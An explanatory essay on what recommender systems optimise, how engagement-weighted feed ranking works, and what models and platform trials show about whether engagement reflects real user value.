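# Replacing engagement as the goal of recommender systems: the investment required, and what engagement still reveals about user value

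## What do recommender systems optimise, and what counts as engagement?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for each user. Unlike a search engine, it needs no query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) gives news as a case where this matters, since nobody can search for an event they have not heard of. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a day-long workshop of 18 people with seven major platforms represented, reports that most large social platforms order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement. Predicted engagement here means how likely each user is to click on, like, comment on, share or spend time on an item.

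A click carries some information about a person's preferences. Someone who opens every article about cycling and none about golf probably prefers cycling, and economists would call this a revealed preference, one inferred from what people do. But people also click on clickbait, and they get very little from it when the article disappoints them. In a statement that Social Media Today reproduced, Pinterest calls engagement a "critical signal" but says that optimising purely for it can bring up clickbait or worse, including what its chief executive, Bill Ready, describes as the "car crash we can't look away from".

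Outside researchers have argued the second point. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to an out-group, compared with a chronological feed. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a similar complaint, that the feed on the same platform, now called X, treats outrage as interest. Judging such findings, or saying what a platform should do instead, requires knowing where in the system an objective sits.

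### How a feed is built

X offers the most detailed public view of a working feed. In August 2026 it released the code for its "For You" feed together with the numerical weights, which Antipov (2026) set out for the Russian trade press in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. But X withheld the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

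When a user opens the app, the system first gathers candidates. One component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows. Others search for posts from strangers and narrow millions of possibilities to a small set. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts containing muted words. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, reports that a few thousand candidates go in and 35 posts reach the screen.

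A model then predicts what the user would do with each candidate. X's model estimates separate probabilities for a like, a reply, a repost, a copied link, a block, a report and many other actions, about sixty in all by JOPR's count. Facebook's feed works similarly. According to Meta, it uses thousands of signals, such as how often a user comments on videos or how many people follow a Page, as inputs to more than 100 prediction models.

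The system now has dozens of numbers for every post and needs one. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

ranking score = (weight 1 × prediction 1) + (weight 2 × prediction 2) + …

Engineers also call this sum the value function or value model. In X's published configuration, a predicted like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a copied link 20. The weights are negative for "not interested" (−43.2), muting the author (−58.8) and a report (−234).

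These weights multiply the predicted probability that this viewer will act, not counts of what other people have already done. After the release, some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note to the code to correct them. Antipov explains that reports are, on average, more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so their weight has to be large for the prediction to matter. If a user had, hypothetically, a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like would add 0.05 to the score and the report would subtract about 0.023.

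X and Facebook adjust the ranking that the weighted sum produces, so even a feed "ranked by engagement" contains a good deal that the platform put there for other reasons. X multiplies the score of a post from an account the user does not follow by 0.75. It also reduces the scores of repeated posts by one author, so that by JOPR's calculation the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%. Another rule can lift a little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place, which gives new authors a chance to find an audience. X also spreads out similar posts. Facebook avoids showing several posts in a row from one Page or Group, and then mixes in recommended posts and advertisements.

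People choose the weights and change them. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, the earlier formula that Twitter published in 2023 appeared to leave out how long a user would pause on a post, which was a good thing because people pause on trash they would never share. JOPR reads the 2026 configuration as counting that time, with a weight of 0.004 per predicted second. There is also no agreed method for finding the best weights. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms often want the weights that would maximise long-term retention, meaning whether and how often people come back, but that these are hard to estimate, so practice differs from one company to the next.

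An invented example shows how much the choice of what to optimise matters. For each of two posts, a model has predicted whether the user will click, whether they will comment, and whether they would say, if asked, that the post was "worth my time".

| | Click | Comment | "Worth my time" | Score with weights 1, 5, 0 | Score with weights 1, 5, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
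| Post B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

With no weight on the survey answer, A leads B by 0.55 to 0.25. If the engineers raise that weight to 1, the same predictions put B ahead by 0.85 to 0.75. The order changes once the survey weight passes 0.75. If the engineers keep the survey weight at 1 but raise the weight on comments from 5 to 10, A leads again, by 1.00 to 0.95. The effect of adding a survey to the formula therefore depends on its weight relative to everything else, and the change helps the user only if the model can predict the survey answer reasonably well.

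### Six classes of metric

"Worth my time" is a different kind of measurement from a click, and calling everything a platform records "engagement" causes a good deal of confusion. Cunningham and colleagues sort these metrics into six classes.

| Class | What it measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether and how often a person chooses to use the platform | Daily or monthly active users, number of sessions |
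| Engagement | A user's action on an item | Click, like, comment, repost, watch time |
| Quality metric | A property of the item, whoever the viewer is | Scores for spam, toxicity or informativeness |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer about one item | "Is this post worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | A user's answer about the whole experience, or about their own attitudes or well-being | Satisfaction with the platform, recent experience of bullying |
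| User control | A setting or button that affects what appears in the feed later | Follow, block, mute a word, "see less like this" |

Engagement and retention are the two terms people most often confuse. Watching a video to the end counts as engagement, while opening the app again the next day counts as retention. The two usually rise together when a platform ranks by predicted engagement, but a person can click often this week and stop using the service next month.

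Some of the other categories are harder to separate. Cunningham and colleagues count a like as engagement because it is a social act that other people can see, while a control acts directly on the feed. Likes still resemble controls, since users press the button deliberately and it may well shape later recommendations. "See more" and "see less" can be either survey answers or controls. They are survey answers when a platform asks a random sample of users about a post, and controls when the buttons are always available. On Facebook, pressing "Show less" temporarily lowers the ranking score of that post and others like it.

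By this classification, X's ranking score combines engagement with controls. Blocking, muting, reporting and "not interested" are controls with the largest weights in absolute value, though users rarely take these actions. Following an author is also a control, with a weight of 4. Facebook's score is even more mixed. Meta sorts its prediction models into three groups by how well they indicate that a post will be valuable. The top group mostly predicts engagement, such as clicks, shares, comments and viewing time. The prediction that a user will find a post "worth your time" is in the middle group. A predicted angry reaction lowers a post's ranking, even though it is a form of engagement.

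A platform can therefore truthfully say that it does not rank by engagement alone, even though engagement mostly determines its rankings.

### Four levels of objective

A company also pursues goals outside the ranking score. Staff look at other metrics to decide which version of the score to use.

They get those numbers from randomised product tests, often called A/B tests. The platform randomly assigns some users to a changed version of the feed and leaves others on the current one. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the change. A test before launch typically runs for one or two weeks. To measure later effects, a platform keeps a holdout, a randomly chosen group that goes without the change for months or years while everyone else has it. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a group of users on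 a chronological feed as a holdout.

Both designs have limits. These tests usually compare one group of viewers with another, so they miss how a ranking change affects the people who write the posts, or a viewer's friends in the other group. The label "chronological" can also mislead. Cunningham and colleagues point out that "chronological" test groups have typically kept some quality filters and diversity rules, while the comparison groups had the full production ranking, which includes much besides predicted engagement. The difference between the groups is therefore not the effect of engagement prediction alone.

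With that in hand, one can separate the four levels at which Cunningham and colleagues say a metric can be "the objective".

The company goal is the highest level, and is daily active users, revenue, or perhaps the share of views that go to posts that break the rules. The goals of individual teams come next. They are usually set for six to twelve months, and analysts check them by comparing ordinary users with a holdout group. The third level is the launch test, in which a team uses a week or two of clicks, views and quality scores to decide whether to release a feature. The ranking score is the lowest level, and the only one that acts on individual posts.

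A company's executives may care about daily active users while its feed ranks items by the sum of their predicted clicks and comments. "The platform maximises engagement" then describes the ranking score but not the company's goal. The executives might gladly accept fewer clicks in exchange for more returning users, if someone could show them that trade-off.

The effect of a ranking change on engagement can take a long time to appear. Facebook once removed some quality terms from the feed's ranking score for a random group of users, including terms that push down clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with views of posts up by about 0.4%. After two years they were less active than everybody else. Cunningham and colleagues take the first result from internal Facebook documents and the second from the journalist Jeff Horwitz.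 They don't give the size of the later decline, so it may have been small. Even with the same company goal, a team would have removed the quality terms if it had relied on a short launch test, but kept them if it had waited for the two-year result.

The same problem applies to the invented posts. Suppose a team puts a weight of 1 on the survey prediction, so that posts like B replace posts like A at the top of the feed. If the model's predictions are right, clicks in that position fall from 30 per hundred views to 15, and comments from 5 to 2. A launch test that counts clicks will record a failure, and the team will restore the old weights. To change what users see permanently, the company would have to change the test's measure of success as well as the formula.

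A survey in the ranking score is therefore also weak evidence of a company's aims. The company may have kept the survey because it raised daily use, and might drop it if it stopped doing so. This may matter little to users while satisfaction and daily use move together, but when they diverge, the higher-level goal of daily use determines what the company keeps.

### What "user value" can mean

Suppose a company did want to put user value at the top. It would still have to say which kind.

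The simplest standard of user value is immediate satisfaction, where the person wants the item when they see it and enjoys it. Engagement comes closest to measuring this, though people also click out of curiosity or irritation. A stricter standard is endorsement on reflection, meaning that the person later thinks the item was worth seeing. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, acknowledged in 2018 that people on average engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they do not like it.

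Well-being over time is a separate matter, because people can endorse what harms them. Stray and colleagues give the example of someone with an eating disorder who wants to watch dieting videos. She may choose them and, if asked, say they were worth her time. If research shows that such videos make people in her position worse, respect for her choices conflicts with concern for her health. Stray and colleagues ask whether it would then be reasonable, or even obligatory, for the platform to go against her stated wish, and they leave the question open. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes that surveys will settle what users value.

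All of this concerns the person viewing the feed. A feed also affects the people who make the content and people who do not use the platform at all, whom Stray and colleagues count among its stakeholders. A reader might enjoy a hostile post about the other political party, still approve of it the next day and suffer nothing from it, while the post harms its targets and the wider public debate. Strictly speaking, this harm falls outside value to the user, and no measure of one viewer's satisfaction will capture it, but many critics of engagement have it in mind when they ask for less hostile politics.

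Differing time scales make the choice harder. Entertainment may satisfy a need today, while more informative content brings benefits later, partly to other people, who gain from having informed neighbours. A platform that gives up engagement still has to choose among these aims, because a ranking system needs some quantity to rank by. Stray and colleagues note that a rule against false news does not determine which true news to show.

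Facebook's survey questions measure different kinds of value. To answer "Is this post worth your time?", users reflect on the post's value to themselves. In 2020, the company also asked users "Is this kind of post good for the world?", which concerns its effect on everyone else. A post can easily do well on one question and badly on the other.

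## Why do people engage with things they do not value?

A platform that ranks by predicted engagement assumes that users' revealed preferences, the ones shown by their choices, are their real ones. Economists trust choices because what people say is often unreliable. Stafford gives typical examples in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*. People say they would pay more for healthy food but order the cheap burger at every meal, and they say they want independent bookshops in town but buy online until the shops close.

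The case for relying on behaviour is even stronger for recommender systems. Users produce behavioural data on every visit without any effort, while surveys interrupt them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) says that surveys also yield orders of magnitude less data. Behaviour is also harder to fake. Stray and colleagues note that people may misrepresent what they think if they expect this to bring them better recommendations, but faking a love of long documentaries through behaviour would take hours of watching them. Designers also have reasons besides profit to use engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a browser plug-in that reorders a feed purely for the user's benefit. If it had only the user's activity to go on, it too would have to put the most engaging items first.

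Kleinberg and colleagues nevertheless think the assumption is wrong, and they explain why with a bowl of potato chips. A party guest eats nearly all of them. The host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, while she is hoping he will put it somewhere else. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, she might well have wanted more. They assume that the platform's only aim, like the host's, is to make people happy, so any failures in their model come from misreading behaviour rather than pursuing advertising revenue.

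### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A longer session can be worth less to the user. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that after each item a user continues to another with probability q, so her sessions average 1/(1 − q) items. On one feed, q is 0.5, each item gives her 1.0 of value, and the time it takes would otherwise be worth 0.5 to her. Her sessions average two items, and each session leaves her 1 better off on average. On another feed, q is 0.9 and each item gives her only 0.3 of value, while the time is still worth 0.5. Her sessions average ten items, so engagement is five times as high, but each session leaves her 2 worse off on average.

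Someone who weighed up each item would not keep going if doing so left them worse off nine times out of ten. Kleinberg and colleagues explain this behaviour by dividing the user into two selves, system 1 and system 2. They take the names from psychologists' terms for fast and slow thinking, but say their argument doesn't depend on that psychology.

The reflective self gets an average value v from each item for as long as it is interested. After each item it stays interested with probability q, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "span" of the content. Each item takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. An item hooks the impulsive self with probability p, the "moreishness" of the content, and the user then moves straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The reflective self can end the session only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self.

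On average, then, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items that she wants, followed by p/(1 − p) items after she has had enough. The later items cost her time and give her nothing. Adding up the two parts gives:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

user value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness and span both make the session longer, but moreishness lowers its value, while span raises it if the items are worth the time. The table applies these formulas to three made-up feeds, with v = 3 and W = 1.

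| Feed | Span (q) | Moreishness (p) | Session length | User value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 0 | 2 items | 4 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 5/6 | 0 | 6 items | 12 |
| Harder to put down | 1/2 | 4/5 | 6 items | 0 |

An engineer who tested either change would see sessions grow from two items to six and would call it a success, even though one change tripled the feed's value to the user and the other eliminated it.

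The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It foresees how the impulsive self will behave and stays away if it expects a visit to do more harm than good. If the engineer made the third feed any more moreish, the user would quit and engagement would fall from six items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can vary only moreishness, the feed with the longest sessions leaves the user with exactly zero value. They connect this result with heavy users who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts. Because the reflective self decides whether to visit, the user in the earlier example, who loses 2 on every visit, would not normally open the app. She might still end up there if a friend's message contained an embedded video, because she would be watching before she had decided whether to.

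Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement is close to the best thing a platform can do for its users when no content is very moreish and all content has roughly equal value. They also give an upper limit on the loss to users when these conditions hold only approximately. For example, if moreishness never exceeds 0.05, every available feed has an average value per item within 0.05 of 3, and sessions on the best possible feed last ten items, then maximising engagement loses the user at most about 1.2 out of a total value of roughly 20.

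Engagement can mislead even when nobody acts on impulse, which is why equal value matters as well as low moreishness. A platform might replace one short instructional video with a long series that teaches the same thing. Users stay longer because the lesson takes longer, and each item is worth less to them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in their model, whenever the most engaging feed differs from the most valuable one, the most engaging feed is either more moreish or has both a longer span and a lower value per item.

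A platform cannot find out which case it is in by collecting more data on behaviour within sessions. Measuring session length more precisely, across more users, would establish that the sessions last six items, but both explanations would still fit. The platform needs another kind of information. It could ask people after a session how worthwhile it was and compare their answers with the session's length. In the model, value eventually falls as sessions get longer if moreishness is greater than span, and eventually rises if span is greater. The platform could also insert a pause. A user who still wants more will carry on after it, and one who was merely hooked will probably leave. But an engineer can read the result this way only by assuming that a pause gives the reflective self a chance to act. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that such inferences depend on the designer's intuition about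 what a feature does and cannot come from data alone.

Other theorists are more hopeful that behaviour can reveal what people value. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, a 2025 extension of the model, the reflective self decides whether to engage with a recommendation and the impulsive self decides for how long. If that is right, the decision to start a video reveals something about considered preferences, but the time spent watching it reveals very little. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) presents a general model of choice in which a deliberate system is active with some fixed probability, and otherwise a quick, biased and partly random system chooses. If people's choices satisfy five conditions, an observer can use them to determine both the probability that the deliberate system is active and the tastes of each system.

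This shows that behaviour can in principle separate the two selves, but only if we assume beforehand how each self behaves, including that the deliberate one chooses optimally. An engineer who doubts those assumptions can't test them with the same data.

### A loss without inner conflict

People can also get much less from a feed than they could have, even when they never act against their own wishes. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) proposes a model in which users always choose the option they like best. Their choices show which option they prefer, but not by how much.

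In each round, the platform recommends two items, and the user picks one or does something else. Every item is either popular or niche. Popular items have the same moderate value for everybody, apart from some random variation. Most users find niche items slightly worse than doing something else, at a value of −1, but a small fraction p of users love them and value them at (1 − p)/p. If that fraction is 2%, a niche item is worth 49 to each of them. Averaged over all users, niche items are worth zero. The platform sees only what people choose, and at the start it doesn't know who belongs to the minority.

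Besbes and colleagues prove that if the minority of niche lovers is small enough, the platform maximises engagement by showing two popular items in every round. Suppose a popular item is worth 1. A user who sees two of them picks one about 84% of the time. If the platform replaces one with a niche item, a user from the majority picks something only 76% of the time, while a niche lover almost always does. A gain of 16 percentage points among 2% of users doesn't make up for a loss of about 9 points among everyone else. Engagement counts the niche lover's choice once, like any other, even though the niche item is worth 49 to her.

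Besbes and colleagues propose that the platform start by showing one popular and one niche item. If a user picks the niche item, the platform raises its estimate of the probability that she belongs to the minority and keeps showing both kinds. If she passes it over, the estimate falls, and once it is below its starting level the platform shows her only popular items. This tends to happen quickly. When popular items are worth 1 and the minority is very small, a majority user picks the niche item only about 9% of the time, so one round is usually enough to identify her. Keeping a popular item on the list throughout stops most users from leaving while the platform learns which group they belong to.

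How much engagement the platform loses depends on how much it values future rounds. If it considers only the current round, the mixed list reduces engagement by 10.6% and raises average user value by 29.3%. If it values each round at 99% of the one before, engagement falls by 0.12% and user value rises by 53.4%. The platform does not have to measure user value to achieve these gains.

A real service should expect a gain smaller than 53%. All of the gain goes to the minority, and the majority lose a little while the platform learns about them. The gain is also large because Besbes and colleagues assume that the rarer a taste is, the more intensely people who have it feel it. Under this assumption, the minority's enjoyment adds about 1 to the average however small the minority becomes, compared with the 1.9 or so that everyone gets from the popular list. In simulations, they dropped the assumption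 that the platform knows how tastes are distributed, tried other distributions, and had the platform show a mixed list for a fixed number of rounds before customising. They again found large gains in value for little loss of engagement, but chiefly where few users liked niche items at all, since the platform has less to discover if most people mildly enjoy most things.

In the more favourable model of *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a paper about Netflix, engagement and the quality of the match improve together. The system recommends the most popular title when it cannot tell what a viewer would like. Better predictions move viewers from this default to their own favourite, and more of them end up watching something. The two models are compatible because the Netflix model concerns what happens once predictions improve, while Besbes and colleagues account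 for the many people who are shown items they don't want while the platform is improving them.

### Enrichment and temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) also study inner conflict in *Recommendation and Temptation*, but they focus on which item a person picks rather than how long she stays. One of them once ordered "Lawrence of Arabia", a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD service, sent it back unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do. A system that had learned this customer's considered tastes perfectly would have recommended the film, but the customer would still have sent it back unwatched.

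Each item in their model has two separate attributes for each user. Enrichment is the value she gets from consuming it, and temptation is its immediate pull. She picks whichever available option has the highest choice score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to enrichment at the moment of choosing. She could always do something else instead, such as sleep, study or open another app, and that alternative has its own enrichment and temptation. The platform's goal is to maximise the enrichment she consumes, on or off the platform.

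The next table applies the rule to invented options, for a user whose λ is 0.25.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Popular-science video | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Prank clip | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Online gambling (off the platform) | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Revising for an exam (off the platform) | 12 | 1 | 3.75 |

Suppose her alternative tonight is gambling. If the platform recommends the documentary, she gambles and gets nothing. If it recommends the popular-science video, she watches it and gets 6. If it recommends both the video and the prank clip, she picks the clip and gets 1. On the night before an exam, when her alternative is revision, every item on the platform would draw her away from something better, so it is best to recommend nothing.

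Anwar and colleagues prove that a simple rule is optimal when the platform knows everything except which alternative a user has at a given moment. In each round, the platform should recommend the item that leads to the most enrichment on average, allowing for the chance that the user turns it down. This is demanding in practice because the platform has to know about people's lives outside the app. Anwar and colleagues suggest brief surveys about how enriching users' activities outside the app are.

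In the researchers' model, a rating also mixes enrichment with temptation, but it gives enrichment more weight than the original choice did. Even a perfect rating can lead to the wrong recommendation. In simulations where the platform's items were more enriching and less tempting than the alternatives, ranking by clicks gave users more enrichment than ranking by ratings, because clicks favoured items that kept people away from something worse. This result deserves attention from anyone who wants to replace clicks with survey answers, because the researchers share that aim.

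Anwar and colleagues' method beat all the others in every scenario they report, but they simulated the users with the same model that the method assumes. The test with real data has a similar weakness, because they took ratings from MovieLens, a film-rating site, assumed that temptation had no influence on them, and simulated the missing clicks. They also say the model suits YouTube or Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than feeds such as X or Instagram, where a person has consumed a post almost as soon as it appears.

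Besbes and colleagues give a designer the opposite advice from Anwar and colleagues about adding an unfamiliar item to a list. The extra item can be a discovery and does little harm if users choose what is best for them, but it can displace everything better if they choose partly by temptation. Kleinberg and colleagues find both effects when they extend their model to lists. More options improve the reflective self's choice but also raise the chance that one of them tempts the impulsive self. The number of options that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, though Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case where it is lower.

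### Which self should a platform serve?

The idea that platforms learn from people's impulses rather than their considered judgements has become a general explanation for what is wrong with social media. Lerman (2026) offers a recent version in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*. Functional misalignment is Lerman's term for a systematic mismatch between the behaviour algorithms are built to predict and the human goals the predictions are supposed to serve. According to Lerman, fast emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. A model that learns from behaviour will therefore learn mostly about these reactions, even if nobody at the company intends it. What the model shows people then influences their behaviour, which becomes the data for the next round of training.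 Lerman argues that this loop, repeated across millions of users, contributes to polarisation and poor mental health.

The point about predictability is useful because none of the three models explains why an algorithm would pick up impulses in particular. But Lerman proposes a framework and a research programme without testing the framework. One of the main experiments cited, MusicLab, asked people to evaluate unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. The songs that became popular varied widely between identical settings, and quality predicted popularity poorly. This is good evidence that early popularity leads to more popularity, but it is little evidence about impulse and reflection, because the listeners were following one another and not necessarily acting against their own judgement. Lerman also goes further than Kleinberg and colleagues, who warn against assuming that every appeal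 to the impulsive self makes people worse off.

All of this assumes that the reflective self's wishes are the ones that count. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat its preferences as the person's "actual" preferences. Anwar and colleagues describe the decision as a choice of which self to serve, and predict that users who could choose at the outset would always take the recommender that maximises enrichment. They may be right, but in their account the reflective self makes that choice, so the choice does not show that its preferences should take priority.

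Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, gives a philosophical argument for favouring reflective preferences. It draws on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as a smoker's desire for another cigarette, and second-order desires, which are desires about what to want, such as the smoker's desire to be free of that craving. On Frankfurt's view, a person's will is her own when she acts on desires she endorses, and she is estranged from herself when she does not. Reflective preferences would then have priority because they are part of who she is trying to be, whether or not they predict what she will enjoy. Brown concludes that current recommenders frustrate people's second-order desires by relying on uninformative behavioural signals.

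One reply is that people may not have reflective preferences until a survey asks for them, since psychologists have found that people construct some preferences only when asked. Brown accepts this, and describes a lawyer who realises that she would rather be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself practising law. The question "Is this post worth your time?" may therefore partly create the opinion it appears to measure, and a different wording might create a different opinion. Brown answers that constructing a preference well still requires self-knowledge, so it does not follow that every answer is equally good. That seems right, but a person who taps a survey button between two videos reflects little. Clicks have the same problem, since people also form the wish to watch something when they see its thumbnail.

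Guilt is also an uncertain sign that a person does not value something. Ashton and Franklin (2022) define a guilty pleasure as something a person likes while wishing that she did not. That wish may reflect her real interests, or only an idea of how a serious person spends the evening. Stafford contrasts his listening record with his stated taste in music, which he calls "pretentious blathering", and it is hard to see why his stated taste should determine what is recommended to him. A tired person who watches something silly and feels slightly ashamed of it may have had the rest she needed.

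Kleinberg and colleagues' model allows for this. The qualities that make content hard to put down often also make it more enjoyable. In the original feed from the first table, the user gets a value of 4 and never stays longer than she wants. Suppose that making the feed more moreish also improves the items, so that when p reaches 0.5 each item is worth 4 instead of 3. She now consumes one more item than she wanted on a typical visit and may well regret it, yet her total value has risen from 4 to 5. A platform that minimised regret would take this feed away from her. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, users who avoid a platform altogether also have no regretful use. Regret is therefore a poor thing to minimise, though it can help show how moreish the content is.

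These arguments therefore make it hard to defend any simple rule for inferring what users value. An article by Thorburn, Stray and Bengani, announced in CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), argues that we cannot learn what people want, or what is best for them, by observing their choices. Taken literally, that is too strong, because choices track value well when content is not very moreish and its value is fairly even. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommender systems has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories which decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. Using survey answers instead of clicks also needs a defence, because it does not supply that account.

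It seems reasonable to give a reflective preference more weight when a person states it consistently at different times and is willing to give something up for it. For example, some platforms let users add reminders to take a break. Someone who turns one on chooses to be interrupted so that she will use the platform less later, and even a believer in revealed preference has to take that choice into account. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching whether more users adopt such reminders as a platform tunes its feed for engagement. If they do, the extra engagement is probably making them worse off. A vague sense of guilt afterwards is much weaker evidence, and experiments on overuse are valuable largely because they can distinguish such guilt from a consistent preference that people will give something up for.

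## Do feeds ranked by engagement give people more of what they want?

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person's reflective self decides whether to open an app. If real users decide this way, the ones who keep coming back to a feed probably get something from it. Several platforms have tested this by replacing a random group of users' ranked feed with one ordered mainly by time of posting.

### What happens when a platform turns its ranking off

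The published results, which Cunningham and colleagues collected, are now several years old.

| Platform and date | Length of test | Result on the near-chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 10 days | Time spent fell 3% and was still falling when the test ended |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent fell about 20% on average |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent fell about 10% on average |
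| Twitter, group kept since 2016 | Several years (published 2022) | Users saw about 38% fewer posts a day |

Use fell in every case. The two Facebook results may differ because habits take time to change, and the decline in the 2018 test had not levelled off after ten days. The Twitter figure isn't directly comparable with the others because it counts posts rather than minutes, and someone who reads each post more slowly will see fewer of them in the same time.

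None of these figures shows how many people stopped coming back, which would be more informative because time on a service can grow for reasons that don't benefit the user. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms described substantially lower retention in long-running groups of users with chronological feeds, and that the gap lasted for months or years, but they don't say how large it was.

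In September 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told reporters in Australia that engagement can drop by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply too (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). The Australian government was proposing to make platforms offer a chronological option. According to Infobae's *Director de Instagram afirma que los usuarios “acabarán saturados de contenido”* (2026), Instagram asks people every day whether they are satisfied with the app and whether a particular post was worth their time. Mosseri said both numbers fall sharply on a chronological feed.

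These are the company's own figures. Mosseri gave no exact numbers, and the press reports cite no published study, so outsiders cannot check how many users the tests covered, how long they ran or what else changed in the feed. "As much as 50%" describes the largest fall, and the typical one may be much smaller.

Constantin objects that Mosseri has described what the Australian legislators want, since they regard time on the platform as the harm. This is a fair answer to the engagement figure but not to the satisfaction figure, because a user who spends less time on Instagram and is also less satisfied with it is worse off by the standard that critics of engagement propose. If Meta published the survey results and they proved reliable, they would be better evidence for ranking than any of the falls in use.

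Mosseri's explanation is that a chronological feed fills up with posts from companies, brands and publishers. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a user follows 50 friends who each post once a week, ten creators who each post daily and five brands that each post five times a day. Friends are more than three quarters of the accounts she follows, but they supply only about 17% of the posts in her chronological feed, while the brands supply about 59%. Mosseri adds that the problem would get worse if everyone switched, because the best way to reach people would then be to post more often, and companies can do that most easily. A randomised test would miss this effect, since brands don't change their schedules for a small test group. Constantin replies that professional accounts post so much because Instagram's ranked feed rewarded them for it.

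Instagram has a chronological setting, and Mosseri's "educated guess" is that a low single-digit percentage of Australian users choose it. This is weak evidence that the rest prefer the ranked feed. Mosseri attributes the low figure to people not knowing about the setting, and in Australia the app returns to the ranked feed every time the user reopens it.

On Netflix, the alternative to the current system is a cruder recommender, not a chronological feed. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, first released in 2025, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated how much less people would watch with a cruder recommender. They built a statistical model of what two million American subscribers chose from about 7,000 titles. In the model, recommending a title makes it more attractive, and the researchers estimated how much more from differences in what Netflix had shown to otherwise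 similar people. They then checked the model against an experiment in which Netflix randomly showed people more or fewer titles from particular categories. The model's predictions of what viewers would switch to correlated at 0.86 with the experiment's results.

According to the model, viewing would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 4% if it went back to the kind of algorithm it used ten years earlier. So most of the benefit comes from having some personalisation rather than from the further decade of work on prediction. Netflix did not run these alternatives for its subscribers, and most of the researchers work for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it.

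Zielnicki and colleagues also asked whether people watch recommended titles just because Netflix shows them. They compared how likely a viewer is to watch a title that Netflix recommends to her with how likely an average viewer is to watch it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference arises because the first viewer was more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 42% arises because recommendations have a larger effect on the people Netflix selects for them. Only 7% comes from the effect a recommendation would have on any viewer. Moderately popular titles gain the most from this targeting.

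This is good evidence that the system finds things people will choose, but not that they are glad they chose them. A system that had learned which titles each viewer can't resist would produce the same pattern. Zielnicki and colleagues say that higher retention should reflect some benefit to viewers, but they decline to make precise claims about user value because different mechanisms could produce the same viewing figures and have different implications for user value.

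### What the chronological trials compare

The platforms' trials all share a confound, because they compared a nearly chronological feed with a full production ranking, which includes quality terms as well as predicted engagement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people spend 100 minutes a week on a nearly chronological feed and 110 on a feed ranked by predicted engagement alone. Adding terms that push down clickbait and spam raises this to 125. A trial that compares the first feed with the last will show a gain of 25%, and many readers will attribute all of it to engagement ranking, which produced only 10% by itself. A feed that combined survey answers with the same quality terms might have reached 130, but the trial could not show this because it did not include such a feed.

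These trials show that ranking built mainly on engagement is better than time order at keeping people on a service. They do not show that engagement is the best objective. To test that, researchers need to compare engagement-based ranking with rankings built for other purposes, such as the five that Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

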